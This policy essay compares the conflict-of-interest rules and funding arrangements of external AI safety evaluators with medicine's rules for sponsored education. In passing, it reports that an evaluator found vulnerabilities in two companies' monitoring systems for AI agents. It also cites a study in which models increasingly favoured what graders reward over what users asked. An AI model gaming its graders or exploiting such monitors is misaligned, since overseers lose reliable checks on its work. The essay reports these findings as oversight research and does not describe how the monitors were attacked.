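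Evaluators have nevertheless published findings that the companies would probably have preferred not to see published. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported the same kind of weakness at OpenAI, after a similar test with Redwood Research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study it did with OpenAI, which found that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what their graders would reward over what users had asked for.

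In its November reviews of Anthropic, METR agreed that the company's models in July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It also questioned how Anthropic had described the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company said that AI had not yet made its research faster "by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

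These examples show that evaluators who accept free tokens and company offices can still publish criticism, but not how often they soften a sentence or drop a line of investigation. The terms Anthropic used before October would also have allowed the company to veto a review, which the public might then never have read. Medicine has the same problem with unpublished drug trials.

### Which way would the bias go?

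A drug company almost always gains when doctors prescribe more of its drug, so a sceptical listener knows which claims to discount. An AI company may gain from a reassuring evaluation, which makes it easier to release a model, but it may also gain from an alarming one. A finding that a model is dangerously capable can impress investors and customers, and can help a company argue for stricter rules for the industry if it wants them.

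METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress shows that it can be hard to tell whether a finding favors the company being evaluated. The estimate was awkward for Anthropic, which had publicly said that the speed-up was below two. NPR reports that it also led some people to call for new regulation. But Amodei had already argued in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that the industry should slow down. The estimate supported that argument and suggested that Anthropic was improving its models quickly. It is therefore unclear whether a higher or a lower number would have pleased Anthropic more.

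Evaluators also have their own interests. Alarming findings attract attention and may persuade donors and governments that more evaluators are needed, while reassuring findings may make companies more willing to invite them back. These pressures could cancel out, or one could be much stronger, and the balance may differ between evaluators funded by donations and those that sell their services.

Gifts from a developer's employees add a complication when an evaluator studies that developer's rival. Transluce has many donors at Anthropic and is about to assess OpenAI. If those gifts had any effect, they might make Transluce harsher towards OpenAI. When Transluce publishes findings about a particular system, its policy requires it to disclose funding from the developer's immediate competitors and their employees. Readers will therefore learn about the gifts but, like the estimators in the coin-jar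 experiment, may not know how much to adjust for them.

The direction of bias is easier to predict for some subjects than for others. A company nearly always benefits if an evaluator finds that the company's safeguards work, its staff follow its safety policy or its monitoring catches misbehaving agents. It is much harder to say who benefits from a finding about how capable a model is or how fast AI is improving. METR's reports of vulnerabilities in the two companies' monitoring systems are therefore better evidence of its independence than its estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing.

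Researchers measuring sponsor influence would have to make the same distinction. Lundh and colleagues could count favourable conclusions in drug trials because nearly everyone agrees on what is favourable to a drug company. For AI evaluations, researchers would need to decide which outcome would suit the company before reading the results, and exclude the cases where they couldn't decide. They could then compare evaluators with different funding on the remaining cases, such as tests of safeguards. With so few external evaluations, many by the same organisations, they might not yet have enough cases to detect a difference.

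## How do AI evaluators' independence rules compare with medicine's?

The independence rules AI evaluators have written are looser than medicine's about past jobs, and no outside body enforces them. Their main standard relies on disclosure, whereas ACCME also requires course providers to reduce the effect of a speaker's financial ties. The AI rules are stricter in a few places, such as on shares owned by an evaluator's spouse, which ACCME's rules stopped covering in 2020. Neither set of rules specifically covers people who are discussing a job with the company.

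### What the AI rules require

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published the main standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes and criticises its main clauses on independence. One bars the developer from exercising "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". For other ties, the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", including any shares that a rival of the developer owns in the evaluator. The checklist also asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. A developer that owned most of its evaluator would therefore break the rule on control,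 but an evaluator with a lesser tie can comply by disclosing it.

The AI Evaluator Forum went further in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published in September 2026, six days after Anthropic's chief executive promised to let evaluators work inside the company. The letter says that AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have "other significant commercial business" with them. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. This would allow a flat fee but rule out a bonus for a reassuring report. The letter also says evaluators should "disclose and mitigate" conflicts, which is close to ACCME's rule.

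The rest of the letter recommends that companies bring in several organisations with different expertise as evaluators, give them the same access as highly privileged employees, and protect them from retaliation for unflattering conclusions. It also recommends that companies let evaluators publish, with redactions allowed only for a few reasons, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

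Some current arrangements fall short of these conditions. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic looks like the kind of commercial business the letter rules out. The letter also calls for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff", but Apollo Research can interview OpenAI employees only if the company has approved them.

An arrangement could also meet the letter's terms and still leave readers with little evidence. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), telling METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The letter's exception for intellectual property would probably allow these redactions. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

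### Who wrote the rules, and who enforces them?

Evaluators helped write the standard that they now apply to themselves. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR (2025) reported that its staff had contributed to AEF-1. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were among the first to adopt AEF-1. More than 200 people have signed the open letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and several heads of evaluation organisations. They signed as individuals, so the letter doesn't bind their employers.

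The medical profession also wrote its own rules, but ACCME judges whether other organisations have followed them. It rarely ends a provider's accreditation, but providers know that it can.

An evaluator that ignored AEF-1 would risk only its reputation, and a developer could still choose to work with it. The open letter says conditions like AEF-1's need to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

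The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry association, lists independence of judgement among the features of a good outside assessment, but it describes its members' practices and does not set a standard. Under those practices, developers decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply.

The table compares the two sets of rules, with AI companies in the place of drug and device companies.

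| | ACCME, for medical courses | AI Evaluator Forum, for AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Who is excluded | Companies can't be providers. Their owners and employees can't plan or teach, with a few exceptions. | AEF-1 excludes evaluators that the developer controls. The letter also excludes those that do other significant business with AI companies. |
| How far back ties count | 24 months | AEF-1's question about employment covers only current jobs. The letter gives no period. |
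| What to do about a conflict | Mitigate and disclose it | Disclose it (AEF-1), or disclose and mitigate it (letter) |
| Family | No questions about spouses or partners since 2020 | AEF-1 covers shares owned directly by a spouse, partner or dependant. |
| Job talks | Not covered | AEF-1 has no specific question, only the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. |
| Choice of topic | The provider chooses, but the company decides which courses to fund. | The letter gives evaluators editorial control but doesn't say who chooses the subject. |
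| Penalty for a breach | A progress report, probation or loss of accreditation | None from an outside body |

ACCME's rules are clearer than the AI evaluators' rules about who must stay out and what happens if they don't. Both sets of rules still leave the company some power over which subjects are covered. For example, an AI company can invite evaluators to study only its monitoring systems. The letter's call for several evaluators covering "a range of priority risk areas" would help, but a company could still decide which areas had priority.

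### An evaluator in job talks with Anthropic

A recent case shows how the rules differ in practice. On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic was then preparing what could be the largest public share sale ever (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Bak-Coleman reports that one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, and that METR nevertheless answered "No" to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment.

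That answer was correct, because discussing a job is not the same as having one. METR also disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source. AEF-1's general clause probably required this disclosure, since an evaluator who wants a job offer has a reason to avoid upsetting the people who will decide on it. But the clause requires only disclosure, so the evaluator could keep working on the assessment.

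ACCME's rules would have required even less, because they don't cover future work. A cardiologist who was discussing a job with the maker of a blood thinner could teach a course on blood thinners without telling the audience about the talks. ACCME would bar the cardiologist from teaching the course only once they started the job, although the temptation to please the company may be strongest before the offer arrives.

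The open letter would have required the most, because it calls for mitigation. An evaluator in job talks could collect data but leave the conclusions to colleagues, or could postpone the talks until the report was out. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) already has staff step aside from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. A pending job offer might not count as a financial interest, but stepping aside would work in that case too.

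*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's own test for such cases. Staff are to write down every detail of a conflict and how the person contributed, then ask whether, if METR published all this, a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a better test than a yes-or-no question about current jobs because it takes the person's role into account. Talks about a job matter more if the candidate drafted the main conclusions than if they checked some figures. METR's team was small, so one person could have done a large part of the work. The test's weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess what an outsider would think.

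### Past jobs and consulting work

Bak-Coleman, who also led the study of social media researchers' industry ties, objects that AEF-1's employment question does not cover past employment. Someone could leave a developer on Friday, start evaluating it on Monday and truthfully answer "No". The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months, twice as long as ACCME does.

Bak-Coleman gives two examples of the gap. One researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor on the system card for its GPT-4o model. The researcher later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating that model. Another left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. That report's AEF-1 checklist does not list the earlier job.

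The criticism is right about the employment question, but AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could still cover both cases. Evaluators must then decide for themselves which past ties are relevant, whereas ACCME took the equivalent decision away from speakers in 2020. Specific questions also seem to work better than general ones, judging by the new disclosure form at the German journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*. AEF-1 already has a checklist of questions, so the Forum could easily add one about the previous two years and another about job talks.

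Bak-Coleman also complains that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI and that it ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest. A standard can be good without many medical references, but in this case almost any journal's policy would have provided a model for a look-back period.

A look-back period would not necessarily have changed who did the work. Under ACCME's rules, the end of a financial tie counts as mitigation, so a consultant whose contract had ended could take part as long as the audience knew about it. That seems reasonable for AI evaluators too. Former employees know how a company works and where to look for problems, and an evaluator that excluded them all would lose much of its expertise. They also differ in their attitudes to the company, since some still own its shares and others left because they disagreed with it. Disclosure would at least prompt readers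 to ask about a former employee's shareholdings and reasons for leaving.

### Rivals, relatives and donors

AEF-1's rule on control mentions only the developer whose system is being evaluated, so OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assessed Anthropic. The evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI owned, but the control would not break the rule. Bak-Coleman is right about this gap, which matters because a developer's rival can gain from a harsh report.

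Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI chose in November 2026 as one of its embedded evaluators. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose that stake if Anthropic still owns it. An investment doesn't necessarily bring control, and Bak-Coleman accepts that the companies' announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The open letter's wording is better because it says evaluators should not be owned or governed by "frontier AI companies" in general.

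Medicine usually treats money from a product's competitors as a conflict of interest. A cardiologist giving a talk on one blood thinner would have to report consulting fees from the maker of another. Bak-Coleman also cites the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write treatment guidelines. Their guideline panels let a member with ties to a competing product's maker join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could copy this by letting someone with ties to a competing AI company help design the tests but not decide what the results mean.

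Bak-Coleman's criticism about family ties is less damaging if medicine is the standard. He imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister before assessing it. AEF-1's checklist would not catch this, because its rule on relatives' shares covers only partners and dependants. ACCME's rules would not catch it either, and they would also miss shares owned by a spouse. The rules for auditors of company accounts are stricter. Gyges writes that an accountant would generally have a conflict after living with or dating someone at the company under audit. AEF-1 covers friendships and past relationships only through a general clause. METR disclosed its staff's social ties anyway, but only in general terms.

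Bak-Coleman's objection about donors is harder to address. AEF-1 does not require an evaluator to find out whether its funders own shares in AI companies. In his first article, he mapped the links between investors, charities and the Forum's members, and found that some billionaires both invest in AI companies and fund the charities behind evaluators. He also found that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the groups he examines, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked at a charity that funds AI safety. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspected those companies.

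The comparison is a fair reason to question the word "independent", but the map doesn't show whether evaluators' connections affected what they did. Medicine's rules don't solve this problem either. A course provider must name a drug company that gives it a grant, but if the grant comes from a foundation, it doesn't have to name the foundation's donors who own drug company shares. Transluce already publishes the proportion of its income that comes from AI companies' employees. An evaluator could go further by asking its largest donors about their shares in AI companies and disclosing any refusal to answer.

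People involved in the Forum contacted Bak-Coleman after his first article and pointed him to AEF-1, which answered his question about what their rules were. His second article, on 3 December 2026, was about the gaps he then found in AEF-1.

### Can a rule remove the pressure to be invited back?

Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. He is right that disclosure would achieve little here. Every evaluator that hopes for future access has the same conflict of interest, so the same disclosure would appear in every report and would not help readers tell evaluators apart.

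The open letter partly addresses the problem by calling for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Its ban on rewards tied to findings would also seem to forbid making an invitation depend on a mild report. But the letter doesn't guarantee a second visit, and an evaluator could rarely prove why a company had not invited it back.

Longer agreements would help more. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that evaluators work inside companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. If a company agreed in advance to four such reports, the evaluator could be harsh in the first without losing access for the second. The pressure would return as the agreement neared its end. Charnock and colleagues also mention cooling-off periods in evaluators' contracts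 to protect a company's secrets. Such periods could also stop the company from hiring an evaluator for some months after a report.

METR's experience suggests that evaluators don't always lose access when they criticize a company. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI that automates research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how people used its model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too crude, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests.

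Five months later Anthropic gave METR much greater access. This is a useful counterexample, but it is a single case. METR is better known than most evaluators, and Anthropic had by then publicly named it as an example of the kind of evaluator it wanted. A smaller organisation might be easier to drop.

### What the law adds

Two sets of public rules now refer to independent outside checks. Charnock and colleagues quote the main clause of each, and neither is as detailed as AEF-1. The Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with it. These audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). The law also requires developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

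The word "retain" means the company hires the auditor, so the auditor will still be under pressure to win next year's contract. The audit clause itself doesn't address whether a former employee can take part or whether an auditor can discuss a job with the company. The audit's subject is also narrower than METR's, because an auditor could confirm that a developer had complied with the law without forming its own view of how dangerous the developer's models were.

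Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about what those qualifications and that independence should involve, which suggests that the Code left some details unsettled. In the United States, Anthropic says it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that pledge does not define independence.

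Medicine shows how such laws could be combined with a private standard. ACCME is not a government body either, but its rules matter largely because state boards require doctors to earn credits, which gives providers a reason to stay accredited. A law requiring audits could give AEF-1 similar force if regulators accepted only auditors who met the standard. The Forum would first need to fix the gaps in its employment and control rules, and someone other than the evaluator would need to check the answers.

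### Company-funded courses and fellowships

None of these AI rules covers safety courses or fellowships. AEF-1 and the open letter apply to evaluations, and the Illinois and EU clauses apply to audits and model tests. ACCME's rules apply to teaching. The teachers' academy funded by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI is the AI programme most like sponsored CME, but none of the AI rules covers it either.

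If ACCME's rules applied to the fellowships, Anthropic's researchers could not propose projects or supervise the fellows, because ACCME generally bars a company's employees from planning or teaching courses on subjects related to its products. The fellows would be freer to choose their own questions, but they would lose their mentors, who are probably the programme's greatest benefit. Rules for fellowships would therefore need to let company researchers supervise fellows while limiting the company's control over their work, for instance by guaranteeing that fellows can publish without its approval.

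Journals' disclosure rules cover some of what fellows write, but not the assessments they later work on. Suppose a fellow finishes Anthropic's programme in June and joins an outside evaluator in July, where the first task is to assess Anthropic. Under a policy like *PNAS*'s, the fellow would probably have to declare the stipend in papers submitted over the next four years. AEF-1's employment question would not reveal the stipend, so readers of the assessment would learn about it only if the evaluator decided it was relevant.

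## Can companies pay without choosing whom they pay?

Companies can pay for teaching or testing without choosing who does it, but only if somebody else makes the choice and the companies can't easily stop paying. Medicine has seldom done both. The University of Michigan gave up company money for its courses, and Stanford took it with fewer conditions. Opioid makers jointly funded a training programme in which a regulator wrote the curriculum but the companies chose the teachers. Several AI proposals would let an independent body pick the evaluator, and they differ mainly in who could cut that body's budget.

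### Refusing the money

In June 2010 Michigan became the first US medical school to say it would stop accepting commercial support for CME, MM+M reported. It had been receiving about $1 million a year from industry. *How essential is industry funding for university CME?* (Carlat, 2010) says that the policy would take effect on 1 January 2011, and that the academic department heads had voted for it after a series of town hall meetings. The dean, James Woolliscroft, said the school had reviewed research on how industry-funded CME influences clinical faculty. He told The Michigan Daily that the school would have to raise registration fees and use cheaper venues, and that departments had offered to help cover the loss.

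The loss was small for a programme of that size. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication, which opposed the decision, cited ACCME figures of 499 activities and more than 130,000 physicians in a year. Divided among those physicians, $1 million is less than $8 each. If company money had supported only a tenth of the attendances, replacing it would have cost about $77 per attendance.

The coalition objected that the school would offer less CME. A later ACCME listing shows more activities (823) but about half as many physician participants (63,209). The refusal may not have caused either change, because the counts are years apart and online courses grew a great deal in between.

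Few other institutions followed. Physicians Practice's *Academia Taking a Stand Against Commercial Influence* praises Michigan and the University of Wisconsin but calls such refusals rare. Cost is one likely reason. In a survey reported in I.M. Matters' *Physicians wary of commercially supported CME, but loath to cut it* (2011), medical professionals worried about commercial bias but underestimated what courses cost and would not pay higher fees to replace commercial funding. A large medical school could find $1 million elsewhere, but an education company that relies mostly on grants could not.

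A school that refuses industry money also can't control where that money goes instead. Community Catalyst, a health advocacy group, describes the argument that companies barred from funding accredited courses would spend more on unaccredited events at restaurants, which are more blatantly marketing. Michigan could protect only its own courses from sponsors, and companies could still fund courses at other schools.

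### Fewer conditions on the grant

In 2008, Pfizer stopped funding courses run by commercial education companies. It continued to support hospitals, universities and medical societies, and still chose which of them received its money. The policy closed the route that Parke-Davis had used to promote gabapentin, but other companies kept funding education firms.

Stanford's medical school tried to limit companies' choices by pooling their money. According to MM+M, a company could designate one of four broad areas to fund, but not a specific topic, speaker or activity. It could still lend equipment for a particular activity. Pfizer gave $3 million over three years to fund areas of mutual interest.

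A grant like this removes much of a sponsor's influence over the agenda. If a drug company gave money for heart disease in general, the school could spend it on a course about stopping unnecessary drugs. But Pfizer still chose Stanford and could decline to renew the grant. The grant averaged $1 million a year, as much as Michigan had received from all companies combined. A school that hired permanent staff with such a grant could depend more on one sponsor than a school with twenty small grants for single courses.

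Pfizer's head of medical education grants, Maureen Doyle-Scharff, thought education providers relied too much on drug companies. In MM+M's report on CME funding, she recommended supplementing this support with registration fees, pooled grants and donations from firms outside the drug industry. She also said that so much free education had made CME a "commodity", with doctors focused more on collecting credits than on learning.

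### The opioid training that manufacturers paid for together

In 2012 the FDA required the makers of extended-release and long-acting opioids, which relieve pain for many hours, to fund training in how to prescribe them. MM+M (2012) reported that the courses had to be free or nearly free and open to everyone licensed to prescribe these drugs. Manufacturers formed a consortium to pay for the courses. The consortium had 17 members by March 2013, and the requirement covered 33 companies by 2017.

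The FDA wrote the curriculum outline, which it called a blueprint. Every course had to cover all six sections and end with a test. Accredited providers then wrote the teaching material. ACCME is normally concerned when a course concentrates on particular products, but it allowed this here because the companies did not control the blueprint.

The manufacturers chose the providers. In a 2013 call for applications, which the FDA has published, their consortium invited accredited organisations that represented or employed clinicians, such as medical schools, hospitals and professional societies. It estimated that earlier grants had cost between $62 and $149 per person who finished. By September 2014 it had approved more than 30 providers, according to ACP Internist's *ACP course helps prescribers safely prescribe opioids, meet FDA requirements* (2014).

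The call stated that chronic pain "remains undertreated", although it also described opioid misuse as a major public health problem. It listed what doctors should learn, including how to assess patients for these drugs and how to start, adjust and stop them, but not how to treat pain without opioids. The FDA had set those aims, so a regulator can also give a course a narrow agenda.

Control of the grants also determined which training counted towards the FDA's targets. One provider complained to NAMEC, an association of medical education companies, that it had applied for seven grants in four years before it got one. More than 32,000 doctors finished another provider's course, which used the FDA's blueprint, but none of them counted towards the targets because the consortium had not funded the course.

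The official count fell far short, as HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA’s Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) shows.

| Time since training began | Target for prescribers trained | Prescribers trained | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 80,000 | 37,512 | 47% |
| 3 years | 160,000 | 66,881 | 42% |
| 4 years | 192,000 | 88,316 | 46% |

The last target was for 60% of the roughly 320,000 doctors and others who prescribed these opioids to finish the training, and 27.6% did. The manufacturers said their courses had to compete with many others on opioids, and that prescribers could not tell which ones belonged to the programme. The training was also voluntary. The inspector general recommended making it compulsory, as most members of an FDA advisory committee had in 2016. The FDA refused because it feared a mandate would make it harder for patients to get the drugs.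 The inspector general still lists the recommendation as open.

Sharfstein, Lurie and colleagues (2019) reviewed the programme in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using 9,739 pages of FDA documents. Auditors had found that the courses followed the blueprint closely, except in their financial disclosures. Prescribers who had finished a course knew modestly more than those who had not, but they had volunteered for the survey and may have known more beforehand.

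Nobody could tell whether the training made prescribing safer. Opioid prescribing and the harms from it were already falling before the programme began, and they kept falling. The FDA had asked for studies comparing the outcomes of trained and untrained prescribers, but the companies had not done them by 2017. In 2018 the FDA replaced the goal of reducing harm with one of educating prescribers. That goal is easier to measure, but meeting it doesn't show that patients benefit.

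The inspector general found two further problems that could arise in any industry pool. Some manufacturers marketed opioids deceptively, which may have undermined the courses they were paying for. The consortium also combined its data across companies, which could hide a problem with one company's drug.

The programme is decent evidence that an outside body can control what a sponsored course covers, but poor evidence about whether pooling reduces bias, because there were no comparable courses with individual sponsors. Community Catalyst cites one small comparison that gives some reason to doubt that it does, since having several sponsors does not broaden the teaching if they all sell drugs. A symposium with several drug company sponsors covered a narrower range of topics than a course that a medical school planned for the same period.

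### Four ways to fund AI evaluation

AI companies now mostly choose their own evaluators. In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX each agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Each company can therefore hire and pay its own auditor, as Anthropic does with Accenture.

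Licensing auditors would not be enough to change this. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* supports a system in which the government sets safety standards, licensed organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in. Licensing would keep out unqualified firms, but if companies could pick any licensed firm, the firms would still have a reason to be known as easy to work with.

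#### The clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists proposed in September 2026 that a federal clearinghouse choose who audits AI companies. Audit firms would have to meet its minimum standards. AI companies that opted in would pay a fee, and the clearinghouse would assign an accredited firm to each audit. The government would oversee the firms directly. A company would know it was going to be audited but could not choose a lenient auditor.

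The proposal's weak point is that the fee is opt-in, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out unless customers or regulators insisted on an audit. The clearinghouse would also need protection from political pressure. The Federation wants private auditors to do the work because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But a federal clearinghouse that assigned those auditors would face some of the same pressure.

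The nearest precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created to oversee the auditors of listed companies. A compulsory fee funds it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, appoints the board's five members and approves its budget and the fee, according to SEC's *Audit Regulators and Cliff Hangers*. The companies therefore can't cut the board's funding, but Congress can. MIAG (2025), a group of investor advocates, objected to a bill that would have abolished the board and removed its funding.

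The board is a precedent for the fee but not for assigning auditors, because listed companies still hire their own. POGO's *Accounting’s Big Lie* argues that this gives auditors a reason to please their clients, and considers having a regulator, a stock exchange or an insurer assign auditors instead.

#### The pooled assessment fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes starting with the companies rather than the government. Each leading AI company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and decide who qualified and which methods they could use.

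Evaluators would have to move on from a company after a set period so that they did not become too close to it. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie's proposal does not legally require companies to pay, so the fund would depend on their willingness to keep contributing. The fund would need some other source of authority to punish a company that left.

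#### The existing pool

The AI Safety Fund shows what companies have been willing to do so far. Its founders contributed just over $10 million in total, about what the smallest contributor to the proposed assessment fund would pay in one round. The AI Safety Fund pays for research and does not assign evaluators to its sponsors' models.

Koivula and Tlaie cited the Meridian Institute's management of the fund as a precedent for independent administration, but Meridian has since closed and the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, has taken over. Nothing suggests that the companies arranged this to gain control, but a fund with no legal protection can lose its independence simply because its manager closes.

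#### Government evaluation

A government could also test models itself, with public money. A centre in the US Department of Commerce does some of this. Insurance Journal reported in May 2026 that wider testing by the centre might help regulators enforce existing laws against AI companies. *A National AI Laboratory*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federally funded research centre that could recruit from the same pool of people as industry.

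A publicly funded body can still outsource testing to a private company. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that the centre's predecessor authorised Scale AI to assess models on its behalf. Scale AI also sells data and services to AI developers, so it had a commercial interest in good relations with the companies whose models it might test.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Who sets the scope | Who can cut the budget |
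|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The company | The company | The company and evaluator, by agreement | The company |
| Clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The clearinghouse | Probably the clearinghouse, through its standards | Companies, by leaving, and Congress |
| Pooled assessment fund | AI companies, with some donations | The fund | The fund, through its approved methods | Companies, by leaving |
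| AI Safety Fund | Four companies and philanthropic partners | The companies' association chooses researchers | The association, through its calls for proposals | The contributors |
| Government evaluation | Taxpayers | The government | The government | Congress and the president |

What an audit covers can matter as much as who conducts it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but apparently covered too little to change employers' behavior. Even a fully independent auditor would have produced reassuring reports under that law.

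### An invented example with five companies

Suppose an evaluator has an income of $10 million a year under direct contracting. Company A pays it $5 million for evaluations, company B pays it $2 million, and foundations give it $3 million. If company A dislikes a report and does not renew its contract, the evaluator loses half its income.

Now suppose five companies each pay a fixed levy of $10 million into a $50 million pool, and an independent body assigns the evaluator $7 million of work. The foundations still give $3 million. If company A leaves and the body cuts all its spending evenly, the evaluator's loss is its share of income from the pool multiplied by company A's share of the pool:

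70% × 20% = 14%

The largest company's share of the funding depends on how the levy is designed. Under Koivula and Tlaie's rate, a company that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million and one that spent $19 billion would pay $9.5 million. If one company of the larger size and four of the smaller size paid into the pool, the largest would supply 57% of the money.

| Arrangement | Who withdraws | Share of the evaluator's income lost |
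|---|---|---|
| Direct contracts | Company A | 50% |
| Equal levy, voluntary | Company A | 14% |
| Levy based on spending, voluntary | The largest company | 40% |
| Equal levy, voluntary | All five companies | 70% |
| Levy required by law | No company can | 0% |

A levy based on spending is fairer to small companies, but unless the law requires companies to pay it, the largest one keeps nearly as much power as a direct client would have. The fund could reduce this power by capping each contribution or holding a year's spending in reserve.

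The pool probably helps more than these percentages suggest. Under a direct contract, company A can drop an evaluator that criticizes it and hire a different one the same week. In the pool, it could punish that evaluator only by leaving, which would hurt every other evaluator too, and its four rivals would notice.

The calculation covers only money. Company A could pay its levy in full and still refuse to let the evaluator see an unreleased model.

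### Could the companies capture the pool together?

Pooling companies' money protects an evaluator from pressure by any one company, but not from interests the companies share. The opioid makers competed with one another, but all of them gained if doctors felt comfortable prescribing opioids. AI companies compete for customers, but they would all benefit from findings that the industry's safeguards work and that audits can be quick. If they appointed the fund's board, they could choose agreeable evaluators without discussing a particular report.

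The remedy is to keep contributors off the body that assigns the work and to set the levy by law, as with the accounting board. Companies that wanted to apply pressure together would then have to lobby the legislature, which is easier to see than one company quietly not renewing a contract. The body could also publish its assignments so outsiders could check whether harsh evaluators got less work afterwards.

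Moving control to the government creates another risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. Officials who disliked the movement could keep such evaluators out, and a later government could do the same to others. Public criteria and fixed terms for board members would make this harder. Drawing lots among qualified evaluators would prevent both companies and officials from deciding who got a particular case.

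### Would assignment lose expertise or access?

A lottery works only if there are enough good evaluators to choose from. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of advanced models. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the Illinois audit law requires does not exist yet. A company that chooses its own evaluator can also hire people who know its systems, while an assigned evaluator might spend most of a short assessment learning what the previous evaluator already knew.

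This objection is strong now, but it should weaken if a pool provides steady work, because firms have little reason to train specialists when their next contract depends on one of a handful of clients. In the meantime, the assigning body could judge ability and independence separately. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests first identifying who is capable of developing an evaluation, and then which of them are suitable. The body could do the same with assessments and draw lots only among those who passed both steps. Terms of two or three years, with an overlap between the old and new evaluators, would preserve knowledge without making the relationship permanent.

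Some outside assessments don't need an assigned assessor. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds: checking a developer's own tests, testing its safety claims by other methods, and adding expertise or staff to its internal work. A company should be free to choose and pay the people who do the third kind, as long as nobody presents their work as an independent check. Assignment matters most when the public will rely on the assessor's conclusions.

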